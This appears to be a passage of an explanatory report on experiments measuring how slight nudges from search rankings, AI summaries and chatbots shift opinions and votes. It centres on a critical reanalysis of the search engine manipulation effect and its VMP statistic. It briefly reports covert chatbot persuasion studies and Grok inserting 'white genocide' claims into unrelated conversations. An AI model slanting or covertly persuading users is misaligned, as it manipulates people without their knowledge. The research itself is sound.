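# Measuring how small AI suggestions shift beliefs across a population

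## What a small nudge is and how its effect is measured

A small nudge is a suggestion, an ordering or a default that makes one view easier to encounter or express without openly arguing for it. Search engines, writing tools and chatbots produce nudges constantly, because some link has to come first and some word has to come next. Most of these nudges have nothing to do with politics. But a system's output can have a slant, a measurable tendency to favour one side of a question, and a handful of systems serve hundreds of millions of people. Researchers have therefore asked whether a slant that hardly anyone notices can shift opinions or votes across a population. Experiments that direct people to the slanted material often find sizeable shifts, while trials that let people use a system much as they normally would have tended to find far smaller ones.

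The most familiar nudge is the order of search results. Someone looking for a cheap phone, for example, opens one of the first links. Query suggestions appear while the person is still typing, as when a politician's name brings up "age", "net worth" or "scandal". An AI summary is a paragraph that a language model writes above the links, for instance on whether eggs are bad for the heart, and a reader in a hurry may stop there. Sentence completions are the grey words that Google's Smart Compose or Microsoft Outlook offers to someone writing an email. A chatbot's answer can also contain a remark that nobody asked for. For example, a user who wants help with a household budget reads that a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) would ease the strain. In a much cruder case in May 2025, the chatbot Grok put claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations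 about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a study of covert persuasion, opens with this episode.

Open arguments, such as campaign advertisements and canvassers' pitches, are meant to convince, and the recipient can usually tell. A nudge leaves every option in place but makes one more convenient. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language. They used the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a model has when it produces some opinions more often than others while people write with it. They note that this slant may be accidental, may vary between users, and may be invisible even to the system's developers. A chatbot's passing remark is a borderline case because it contains a claim or an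 argument. It counts as a nudge if the user came for something else and the remark stays incidental.

### Clicks, words, opinions and votes

Studies of nudges measure what people click, what they write, what they say they believe, and how they vote, but headlines tend to conflate these outcomes. Clicks are the easiest to record but the hardest to interpret, because a person may open the top link out of convenience and disagree with what it says.

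Writing raises a similar problem, because someone who accepts a suggested sentence to save typing may change the text without changing their mind. Jakesch and colleagues therefore measured the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions separately. They had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one answer. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence, and the writers answered a survey question on the same issue.

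Stated beliefs also differ in how easily they change. A person can come to like a candidate more and still vote for the opponent. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, treat favourability as easier to change than vote intention, and they expect any advertisement that works to move favourability first. Even vote intention is only a survey answer. Because the ballot is secret, researchers studying actual votes usually have to use district totals. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements, compared the Democratic vote share across precincts, and found a very small effect. Turnout is easier to measure for individuals because American states record who voted.

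### A worked example

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line and, in a search company's logs, support for the tram is higher among people who read the company's favourable summaries. This is weak evidence that the summaries changed anyone's mind. Supporters may look up the tram more often than opponents do, or the system may have shown them favourable summaries because of their earlier searches. Randomly assigning who sees the summaries rules out both explanations, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's view of trams. The two groups differ only by chance at the start. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, any later gap between them is the effect of the treatment plus random noise.

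In a hypothetical experiment, ten thousand residents agree to use a search tool for the month before a vote on a tram. Half are randomly assigned to a nudge group, whose AI summaries about the tram list the benefits first and the costs last. The other half see the same points in random order. At the end of the month, everyone says whether they would vote yes.

| | People | Would vote yes | Share |
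|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50.0% |
| Nudge group | 5,000 | 2,650 | 53.0% |
| Nudge group: opened a tram summary | 3,000 | 1,740 | 58.0% |
| Nudge group: never opened one | 2,000 | 910 | 45.5% |

The full groups differ by 3 percentage points. Reporting the same difference as a 6% increase in yes answers (150 on top of 2,500) makes it sound twice as large.

To compare this effect with one measured on, say, a five-point scale, the team needs a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which is the typical spread of answers in a group. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the SD is 0.5, so the effect is 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 SD.

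The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves a difference like this one. Here it is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 5,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 5,000), or about 0.01, which is one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 1.0 to 5.0 points. If the team repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

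The 3 points are the assignment effect, also called the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone in the nudge group and everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they saw the nudge. Exposure means whether and how often a person sees the slanted material, and only 60% of the nudge group saw it at all. If assignment had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those exposed is 3 / 0.60 = 5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3. This is called the complier average causal effect. The division is valid only if assignment can change opinions solely through the slanted summaries and makes nobody less likely to see them.

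The effect can also be measured without the division, by comparing the exposed with the roughly 3,000 residents in the comparison group who opened an evenly ordered summary. In this example, 58% of the exposed and 53% of those residents would vote yes, which gives the same 5-point effect. Comparing the exposed with everyone else gives 58 against 50, or 8 points, which is too high because people who look up the tram liked it better to begin with.

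Velez and colleagues made the same calculation with real data. Assignment to a chatbot that argued covertly about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.034 SD and raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the attitude shift by the increase in exposure gave an effect on the exposed of 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. When they recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the assignment effect was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A scale that combines several questions can detect a shift too small to show up in a single yes-or-no answer.

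### What can go wrong with the answer

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. The tram study would invite one if the final question appeared directly below a glowing summary. Jakesch and colleagues separated the writing task from their central question for this reason. It is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five earlier designs with over 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers were looking for. The results did not change, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently produce demand effects. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports another researcher's explanation. Sood suggests that participants in online surveys may not be attentive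 enough to act on what researchers want. His own data were noisy even though he had recruited only workers who completed at least 95% of their tasks. If he is right, inattention would also shrink real effects, and Mummolo and Peterson's findings would be less reassuring for a study in which people spend fifteen minutes using a mock search engine. The economists' review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough, and that researchers can put bounds on the possible distortion where doubt remains.

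Researchers who test many outcomes can also mistake chance for an effect. With twenty outcomes and no real effect on any of them, one will on average pass the usual 5% test of significance by luck. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, prevents a team from presenting that result as the one it set out to find. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. They had named nine primary outcomes in advance. In one arm, which removed only the advertisements that campaigns had aimed at particular lists of people, support for Donald Trump rose, with a p-value of 0.0069. That would be significant if it were the only test, but after correction for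 the number of tests the p-value was 0.158, well above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team did not treat the rise as real.

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Suppose the tram team had recruited only 400 people and found a difference of half a point. The interval would run from about −9 to +10 points, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. With 100,000 people and a difference of 0.1 points, it would run from −0.5 to 0.7. Whether that rules out a meaningful effect depends on the smallest effect of interest, which is the size, fixed in advance, below which an effect would not matter in practice. If the team had set it at one point, the large study would rule out any effect that matters, while the small study would leave open effects several times that size.

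With 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, Allcott and colleagues could exclude effects above 0.043 SD on political knowledge, polarisation and several other outcomes, and above 0.024 SD on Trump's favourability. This is strong evidence against mass persuasion, but much weaker evidence that advertising isn't worth buying for a campaign. The data rule out a return of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, but campaigns willingly pay for television advertising, which returns about six votes per $1,000 according to an earlier estimate that the paper uses as a comparison.

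### The yardstick from political campaigns

Political scientists judge whether an effect is large by comparing it with what campaigns achieve through open persuasion. Coppock and colleagues provide the standard figure for advertising. During 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign, they showed fresh samples of voters either real campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance, and questioned them right afterwards. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, so this effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coppock and colleagues also point out that if only the significant results had been published, readers would know of four striking effects,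 three of them in the wrong direction. A later note, *Errata*, corrects eight figures in the paper, including the largest positive weekly effect (0.43 scale points, not "more than +0.5"), but leaves the two averages and the conclusions unchanged.

The standard reference on direct campaign contact by mail, telephone, doorstep visit or advertisement is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), which pools 40 existing field experiments and adds nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Where the data allowed, this effect was estimated for the people the contact actually reached. That is about one voter persuaded in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading, and Kalla and Broockman's own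 best estimate is zero.

The effect of contact varies a good deal with timing and the type of election. Contact earlier in the campaign, with a survey soon after, moved votes by 2.1 points on average (−0.2 to 4.5), but in the few studies that surveyed people again later, the effect had disappeared. A nudge experiment that measures opinion minutes after exposure is therefore more like these early contacts than like election day. In referendums and other ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, contact moved votes by 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but its wide interval (−1.4 to 10.4) makes it much less certain than Kalla and Broockman's phrase "clear significant effects" suggests. The invented tram vote is a ballot measure, so its 5-point effect among the exposed would be large but believable. In a general election, the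 same effect would be nearly forty times the benchmark, and readers should want to see the experiment repeated before relying on it.

Researchers are still studying why voters in general elections are so hard to persuade. Broockman and Kalla's *voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info* reports four survey experiments with 113,742 participants in 2020. The results favour the explanation that how far voters move depends on what they already know about a candidate, rather than on blind party loyalty. That leaves more room for nudges to shift beliefs about obscure questions than about famous politicians.

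Neither benchmark perfectly matches a nudge that people meet every day. The advertising figure comes from studies in which researchers had people watch an advertisement, and Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that such studies probably overstate what campaigns achieve amid the noise of real politics. But the figure measures the effect of only one more advertisement on top of hundreds, and Coppock and colleagues note that small effects could matter a great deal if they add up. So far, experiments on whole advertising programmes give little support to that possibility. Allcott and colleagues removed an average of 23 political advertisements a week from people's Facebook feeds and detected no change. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an eight-month, $8.9 million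 programme against Trump in five battleground states and found no average effect on turnout.

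## Biased search rankings: the original experiments and their arithmetic

The best-known claim that a hidden nudge can decide elections concerns the order of search results. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.13 percentage points that Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaign contact shortly before a general election, because the two are in different units. The 20% comes from a measure that Epstein and Robertson devised, and the same data give much smaller numbers as a share of participants.

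### Five experiments on a mock search engine

Epstein and Robertson ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 participants. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in the San Diego area and paid them $25 each. For the fourth, they recruited 2,100 people from all 50 US states through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $1 each. Participants in these four experiments chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. The researchers picked a foreign election so that hardly any participants would already have a preference. Average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 out of 10 in San Diego and 1.9 online.

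The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Its 2,150 participants were English speakers who had not yet voted and were recruited as undecided voters. They chose among Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and their average familiarity with each candidate was between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10.

Participants first read short descriptions of the candidates, rated each candidate, and named the one they would vote for that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to look for more information on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with five pages of six results, each linking to a copy of a real web page. Most stopped well before the limit. All participants then answered the same questions again. Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 pages, and only the order of the links differed between groups.

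To build the biased lists for the Australian election, the team had three independent observers rate how strongly each page favoured Gillard or Abbott. The Gillard list began with the page most favourable to her and continued through weaker ones to neutral pages. The pages favouring Abbott came next, weakest first, so the strongest was in thirtieth and last place. The Abbott list reversed this order. A control group saw a list that alternated between the two candidates. In the Indian experiment, each of the three groups saw a ranking that favoured one of the candidates, so there was no neutral group.

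In the first experiment, a quarter of the people in the biased groups showed some awareness of the slant. Epstein and Robertson then tried to mask it. In the second experiment, they swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, which put one link for the other side on the first page, and awareness fell to 15%. In the third, they swapped positions 3 and 28, and nobody showed awareness. With the same mask, 8.6% showed awareness in the larger online experiment. In India, only 0.5% of participants noticed a slant.

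The researchers acknowledge that these figures are probably too low, because participants counted as aware only if they ticked a box saying that something about the rankings bothered them and then typed a word such as "biased" or "slanted". Noticing the slant did not protect people from it. In the online experiment, the 120 participants who noticed moved toward the favoured candidate somewhat more than the others did, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

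### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson summarise each experiment with a number they call vote manipulation power, or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who did so afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x.

In *Watching the watchers*, a critique of the paper, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig reconstructs the calculation for the first experiment. Of the 34 people who saw the Gillard ranking, 8 chose her before searching and 22 afterwards. Of the 34 who saw the Abbott ranking, 23 chose him before and 24 afterwards. The favoured candidates therefore started with 8 + 23 = 31 votes and gained 14 + 1 = 15, so VMP is 15/31, or 48%. The net gain of 15 votes is 22% of the 68 people who saw a biased ranking, so a VMP of 48% does not mean that nearly half of them changed their minds.

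The same conversion works for all five experiments.

| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Chose the favoured candidate beforehand | Net gain | VMP | Net gain as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 15 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 11 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 260 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
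| India | 2,150 | 728 | 77 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Even after conversion, the American effects are large. In the online experiment, 489 of the 700 people who saw the Gillard ranking (70%) chose her after searching, compared with 228 of the 700 who saw the Abbott ranking (33%). The gap is about fifteen standard errors, and because people were randomly assigned, the order of the links is the only plausible cause. In their Daily Beast article *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung counted 60 comparisons across the five experiments, all in the predicted direction. They had expected to find a few lucky results picked out of noise.

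The participants' ratings suggest that the rankings worked mostly by lowering opinions of the opposing candidate. Among people who saw the list favouring Gillard online, her average impression score fell slightly, from 7.1 out of 10 before searching to 6.9 afterwards, while Abbott's fell from 7.4 to 4.6. Among those who saw the list favouring Abbott, his score fell by half a point and hers by more than two.

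Zweig also criticises the researchers for leaving the control group out of VMP. In the online experiment, Gillard gained 44 votes among the 700 people in the control group, who saw the alternating list, perhaps because she came across better once people had read about both candidates. The raw gains therefore look lopsided, at 172 votes for Gillard from her ranking and only 88 for Abbott from his. After correcting for this drift, Gillard's ranking gained her 128 votes out of 700, or 18.3 percentage points, and Abbott's gained him 132, or 18.9 points. The drift inflates one gain and shrinks the other, so it nearly cancels when VMP pools the two groups. On this point the large experiment holds up better than Zweig suggests. The San Diego experiments, with 34 people in a group, are too small to show whether one candidate benefited more than the other.

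### The Indian voters

In India, the ranking that favoured Gandhi gained him 29 votes among 709 people, the one for Kejriwal 16 among 688, and the one for Modi 32 among 753. Together the three favoured candidates went from 728 votes to 805, which gives a VMP of 77/728 = 10.6%. The gain was 77/2,150, or about 3.6%, of all participants. Zweig prefers to give the range across candidates, which is 2% to 4% of all participants. She also gives the gain as a share of those who had first named someone else, because people who already backed the favoured candidate could not be won over. That share was between 3% and 10%.

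The experiment had no neutral group, but comparing the groups with one another makes it unlikely that the gains reflect a general drift toward a candidate. Support for Modi rose from 57.1% to 61.4% among people who saw the ranking that favoured him and fell from 58.9% to 56.5% among everyone else. The gap between the two groups therefore moved 6.7 points in his favour. The same calculation gives 4.7 points for both Gandhi and Kejriwal. These are differences between a helpful ranking and an unhelpful one, so the effect compared with a balanced list would be smaller.

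Participants answered right after searching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 3.6-point effect would last until election day. It would be impressive if it did, but Kalla and Broockman's estimates for early campaign contact were also much larger when a survey followed soon afterwards. The sample was also far from typical of India, since nine in ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Weighting the results by age, sex and location to match literate Indians lowered VMP only slightly, to 9.4%.

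The drop in VMP from 37% online to 10.6% in India is consistent with people being less swayed when they already know the candidates. Within the American online sample, VMP was 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among those with high familiarity. The difference in India was in the same direction (13.7% against 10.3%) but could easily be due to chance. The two countries also differed in many other ways, including the number of candidates, which by itself changes what VMP measures.

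### Where the 20% and the 80% come from

The only experiment set in a live election produced a VMP of 10.6%, about half the "20% or more" in the paper's abstract. Zweig traces the higher figure to a recalculation of the same Indian data. Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people with what they call "oppositional" responses, which raised VMP to 19.8%. According to Zweig, these people first chose the candidate their ranking favoured and then abandoned him. The arithmetic supports this, because removing 56 early supporters leaves 672 votes before searching without changing the 805 afterwards, and the gain of 133 is 19.8% of 672.

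The justification is that a search company could learn which voters react against a biased ranking and avoid showing it to them. But the researchers identified these voters by their final answers, which no company could know in advance. Some of the 56 may not have been reacting to the ranking, because people without firm views sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Removing only the people who switched away from the favoured candidates produces an apparent effect even when there is none. Suppose the rankings had no effect and 56 people switched in each direction. The favoured candidates would have 728 votes before and 728 after, for a VMP of zero. If the 56 who switched away were removed, the favoured candidates would have 672 votes before and 728 after, for a VMP of 8.3%.

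Epstein and Robertson applied the same step to the last 891 Indian participants, who saw rankings that a local consultant had helped to improve. VMP in this group was 12.3%, compared with 9.5% before the changes, a difference too small to attribute confidently to the consultant. Dropping 28 people raised VMP to 24.5%. The researchers present this as the value they would presumably have found if they had used better rankings from the start and known in advance who would resist.

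The 80% is the VMP for "Moderate Republicans" in the American online experiment. (Zweig places it in India, but the highest figure there was 72.7%, for unemployed men from the state of Kerala.) Epstein and Robertson calculated VMP for many overlapping groups, defined by party, ideology, income, state, religion and combinations such as "female conservatives age 30 and over", and listed the highest and lowest. They call the groups "somewhat arbitrary". Zweig compares the procedure to throwing a fair die until an unlikely run of sixes turns up. Even if the true effect were the same in every group, the estimates for the smallest groups would vary widely, and the highest would look unusually large.

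The groups behind these figures were small. The published 95% interval for Moderate Republicans, 62.5% to 97.5%, matches what the standard formula for a proportion gives for 16 out of 20, so the figure appears to rest on a net gain of about 16 votes. By the same reasoning, the 72.7% from Kerala corresponds to 8 votes gained on a base of 11. Some differences between groups may well be real, since the intervals for Republicans as a whole (VMP 54.4%) and Democrats (37.7%) do not overlap. To find out, researchers would need to name the vulnerable groups in advance and test new participants from them.

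Later publications quote the two inflated figures as if they were the ends of a range. *Search Engine Agendas*, in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, stated that rankings could shift voter preferences by 20% to 80%, depending on party and income. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same research series, attributes a shift of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters" to the 2015 experiments. In *America's Digital Shield*, written testimony to a Texas Senate committee, Epstein (2024) called a shift of 20 percent or more typical, but the net shift in the Indian experiment was less than 4% of participants.

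### A formula for the largest controllable margin

To connect their experiments with elections, Epstein and Robertson propose a formula for W, the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, or a margin of two percentage points.

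Zweig objects that VMP adds up the effects of two opposite manipulations, while anyone rigging a real ranking would favour only one candidate. Some algebra shows how far this objection reaches. Take N undecided voters in a two-candidate race, split evenly, and let a share s of them switch on balance to the favoured candidate. That candidate started with N/2 votes and gains sN, so

VMP = sN / (N/2) = 2s.

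VMP is thus twice the share of voters who switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The favoured candidate ends with N/2 + sN votes and the opponent with N/2 − sN, so the lead is 2sN, or 2s as a share of the undecided. In this case VMP equals the change in the margin, and the formula for W is correct.

In a town of 100,000 voters with the shares from the example above, 8,000 undecided voters are online, and 4,000 of them lean toward each candidate. A VMP of 25% moves 1,000 voters to the favoured side, making the split 5,000 to 3,000. The lead of 2,000 is 2% of the electorate, which matches the formula. A VMP of 25% therefore means that only 12.5% of the undecided voters online, 1,000 of the 8,000, switched.

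Epstein and Robertson calculate VMP correctly but misdescribe it when they introduce it in the formula as the proportion of undecided voters "who can be swayed by SEME". Smithsonian Magazine understandably took this description literally and, using the same example, wrote that search results could push 25 percent of undecided voters to vote for the top-ranked candidate. A later paper from Epstein's group, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, describes VMP as a shift in the proportion of people voting for the favoured candidate. A reader could easily take the 44.1% it reports for ordinary search results as a shift of 44 percentage points, but in an evenly split group it would mean 22 percentage points.

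Pooling the two groups is less of a problem than Zweig believes. VMP divides the combined gains from both rankings by the number of people who already supported the candidate their ranking favored. If the groups start out alike, those supporters make up half of everyone shown a biased ranking, even when one candidate is more popular. VMP therefore works as a measure of the change in margin, which the online experiment confirms. With the control group's drift subtracted, the ranking favoring Gillard changed the margin by 36.6 points and the one favoring Abbott by 37.7, and VMP was 37.1%. Zweig's objection does hold against describing VMP as a share of voters, and against using the pooled figure to predict a ranking's effect on one particular candidate's support.

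With three candidates, VMP equals neither the share of people who switch nor the rise in the favoured candidate's margin. If three equal groups start with the same preferences, the favoured candidates' earlier votes add up to only a third of all participants, so VMP is 3s, where s is the average share who switch. The margin over a rival rises by between s and 2s, depending on which rival loses the votes. Zweig gives a hypothetical case with 600 people in each group, where each ranking raises its candidate's votes from 200 to 420. VMP is then 660/600, or 110%, although fewer than four in ten people have switched.

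Epstein and Robertson adjust their formula for three candidates, putting W at 75% to 100% of its two-candidate value. The lower limit is wrong because they derive it for a race split evenly three ways but still assume that half of the undecided voters lean toward the favoured candidate at the start. The correct share is one third, which gives a lower limit of 50%.

For the Indian data, a VMP of 10.6% and the published range imply that the rankings changed the margin among participants by between 7.9 and 10.6 points. All three measured changes were smaller than that. Gandhi gained 6.5 points on Modi, Kejriwal gained 4.8 points on Modi, and Modi gained 7.2 points on Kejriwal. With the lower limit corrected to 5.3, two of the three fall inside the range.

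### From the mock search engine to an election

Even a correct formula gives a realistic result only if the effect entered into it is realistic. Gelman and Fung argue in The Daily Beast that the experiment almost amounted to asking people to change their minds. Participants gave an opinion, were told to do research, and then gave their opinion again, so they could reasonably assume that their second answer should reflect what they had just read. This problem goes beyond the demand effects that Mummolo and Peterson studied, because participants did not need to guess a hypothesis. Most of the Americans knew nothing about Gillard or Abbott beyond the biographies and the pages they opened.

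Gelman and Fung add that the lists were far more slanted than real search results would be. Someone who wanted a strong case for the other side generally had to go to the fourth or fifth page, which few people do. The masks reduced the slant only slightly, by moving one opposing link onto the first page.

The formula for W also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased ranking and reacts equally strongly. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a short commentary on the Indian results, points out that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. Of Epstein and Robertson's American online participants, 86% said they had done so at some point, but they were recruited online, and having once looked up a politician is a much weaker condition than seeing a biased ranking shortly before voting.

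The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts, and the researchers concede that it may be transient. They speculate that hundreds of exposures over a campaign would make it stronger, but each participant had only one search session. Each new exposure could have less effect than the last, especially if voters hear from the other side in between.

They argue more broadly that search differs from other political media. A candidate can answer an opponent's advertisement with another one, but cannot answer a slant in a dominant search company's rankings and may never learn of it. The slant need not be intentional, since an algorithm that rewards popular pages could favour one candidate by itself. These concerns do not depend on VMP. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee that the company had examined the work and found its method flawed, according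 to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). In the same article, Jacob Shapiro, the Princeton political scientist who edited the 2015 paper for the journal, called for research to "nail down how consequential this is". Epstein acknowledged to Communications of the ACM that there was no evidence that any search company had tried deliberate manipulation.

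The claim still holds for very close elections after a large correction. Epstein and Robertson offer a cautious scenario in which 60% of voters are online and 10% are undecided. With a VMP of 20%, the formula gives a controllable margin of 1.2 points. Replacing the VMP with the changes in margin observed in India, 4.8 to 7.2 points, reduces this to 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is still more than the winning margin in the 2010 Australian election, which was 0.24% according to the paper. To move the result that far, however, the ranking would have to reach every undecided voter online, be as one-sided as the lists on Kadoodle, and have an effect that lasts until the vote.

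## Biased search rankings: replications and null results

Epstein's group has repeated the 2015 experiment several times and usually found effects about as large as those in the original online study. The main null results come from other researchers, who also changed the design by putting results for both sides on the first page, recruiting people with firm opinions, or measuring the outcome differently. Their null results therefore do not by themselves contradict the earlier findings.

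### A British election, with and without warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Shortly before the vote, they recruited 3,600 people through Mechanical Turk, 86% of them American. The mock search engine again offered 30 pages, this time the 15 that most strongly favoured each man. A third of participants saw the Cameron pages first, a third saw the Miliband pages first, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

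VMP was 39.0%, with an interval from 34.2% to 43.9%, compared with 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. In an evenly split group, this means about one in five people shown a biased ranking switched to the favoured candidate on balance. The effect was no smaller even though participants knew Cameron fairly well, with an average familiarity of 5.2 out of 10, compared with 1.9 for the Australian candidates. The VMP of 44.1% in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* came from a smaller repetition, with 208 people, by Epstein's group.

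The 39.0% comes from the 1,200 people in the British experiment who saw no warning. The team randomly assigned another 1,200 to a page with a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the last 1,200 to a page with the same banner plus a label beside every result. The banner cut VMP to 22.1%, and the banner with labels cut it to 13.8%. On an 11-point scale of voting preference, the gap between the two biased groups fell from 2.7 points to 1.7 with the banner and to 0.75 with both.

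The labels led people to look further down the list. Clicks and reading time jumped at the sixteenth result, where the labels switched to the other candidate, so part of the reduction probably came from reading pages favoring that candidate. But participants could also guess the experiment's purpose from a banner announcing the slant, and some may have adjusted their answers to show that they had not been fooled. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of reading those pages.

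VMP was higher among people who noticed the slant without help on the unmarked page (67.9%) than among those who did not (36.8%). The published interval suggests that the higher figure comes from a gain of 19 votes on a base of 28, and people who notice a slant may also search differently from those who don't. Still, this result and the similar pattern in 2015 give no reason to think that noticing a biased ranking is enough to resist it.

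The researchers also report that only the alternating list eliminated the effect completely, and they suggest that search results about elections might need an equal-time rule. That result is true almost by definition, because the alternating list was their control condition, and a list that favours no candidate cannot move people toward a favoured one.

### Artificial intelligence, fracking and sexual orientation

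Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the same procedure to questions unrelated to candidates: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They recruited 1,137 Americans through Mechanical Turk in March 2016 and excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs on the topic.

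The paper's main measure, "manipulation power", is VMP under a broader name. The raw counts allow the same conversion as before.

| Topic | People shown a biased list | Held the favoured view before | Held it after | Manipulation power | Net gain as a share of people | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
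| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5% | 28.6% |

These shifts are smaller than those in the American online experiment but larger than the 3.6% in India. Participants also placed themselves on an 11-point scale, and the gap between the two opposing groups widened by 2.0 points for artificial intelligence, 2.5 for fracking and 1.9 for sexual orientation. This widening shows that the gains were not just a general drift toward one view.

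The weakness is that the slant was poorly hidden. The lists had no mask, and between 29% and 50% of participants noticed the bias, which also makes a demand effect more likely.

Epstein and Li write that other studies have partially or fully replicated the search engine manipulation effect "multiple times". One study they cite in support, by Draws and colleagues, found no effect in its main test.

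### Both sides on one page

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) investigated why biased rankings change minds. People may adopt the majority view among the pages they read, which is an exposure effect. They may also give more weight to a page because it ranked near the top, even if they read just as much from the other side, which is an order effect in the strict sense. Earlier experiments could not distinguish the two because one side dominated the first page of results. According to Draws and colleagues, this was also true of experiments on vaccination and medical treatments, which had found shifts toward the favoured view.

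They therefore built a single page of ten results, five on each side. The "extreme" version put all five results for one side first, the "moderate" version mixed the two sides somewhat, and the "little bias" version mixed them as evenly as possible. At each level, half the lists favoured the supporting side and half the opposing side. The team preregistered the study, recruited 391 people through the survey platform Prolific, and analysed data from 364. Participants all had a mild opinion or none on their assigned topic, and had to spend at least two minutes on the results.

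Participants were split very unevenly across five topics. While 209 searched for whether obesity is a disease, only nine searched for whether zoos should exist. The others read about bottled water, mobile phone radiation or social networking sites.

On a seven-point scale, 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point, and the average change was 1.06 points. But the size of the change did not differ detectably between the three levels of bias (p = 0.19). A Bayesian analysis found the results 8.56 times more likely if the level of bias made no difference than if it did. Participants also rated the three kinds of list as equally diverse, so they do not seem to have noticed the slant.

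The researchers' main test used the absolute change in opinion, which treats a move toward the favoured side the same as a move away from it. Suppose 100 people see a balanced list about zoos, and 50 move one point in favour while 50 move one point against. The average absolute change is one point. Now suppose a pro-zoo list makes 75 people move one point in favour and 25 move one point against. The average absolute change is still one point, so the test would miss the half-point shift in average opinion toward zoos.

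The team had preregistered using the signed change, but switched because half of the lists favoured each side, so signed changes could have cancelled out. Reversing the sign for people who saw an opposing list would have solved that problem and kept the direction. The paper's exploratory results include the signed averages and what people clicked.

| Ranking bias | Supporting share of clicked pages (supporting side first / opposing side first) | Average change in attitude (supporting side first / opposing side first) | Gap in attitude change |
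|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Extreme | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 | 0.67 |

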